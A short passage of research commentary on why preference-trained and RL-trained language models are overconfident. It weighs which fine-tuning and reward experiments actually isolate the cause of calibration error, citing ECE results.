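Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of preference-trained models to preference collapse. They reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning the models further on questions and answers from the subject of the test. They argue that a model can be well calibrated without losing performance up to a certain accuracy. Beyond that point, fine-tuning for higher accuracy also produces calibration error, which they limit by adding a penalty on the ECE.

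Fine-tuning on correct answers with log loss can improve calibration whether the overconfidence came from preference training, memorization or an unfamiliar answer format. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether preference collapse was the cause. The same is true of temperature scaling and of the supervised fine-tuning that Xie and colleagues recommend after reinforcement learning.

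An experiment is better evidence of a cause when it removes only the suspected cause. Deleting one division from GRPO does this. Capping the DPO margin comes close, because it changes only the part of the loss that Huang and colleagues suspected. PPO-M, which corrects the reward model's preference for high confidence scores, also comes close. RLCR, by contrast, adds an incentive that plain RLVR never had, so it shows that a binary reward fails to teach honest confidence, but not that such a reward destroys it.

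The models in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* were already miscalibrated before any RLVR, so a lower ECE after training with the paper's reward doesn't show that RLVR had harmed their calibration. In Damani and colleagues' Qwen3-8B runs, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.34 before reinforcement learning, 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR, so most of the calibration error that RLCR removed was there before training.
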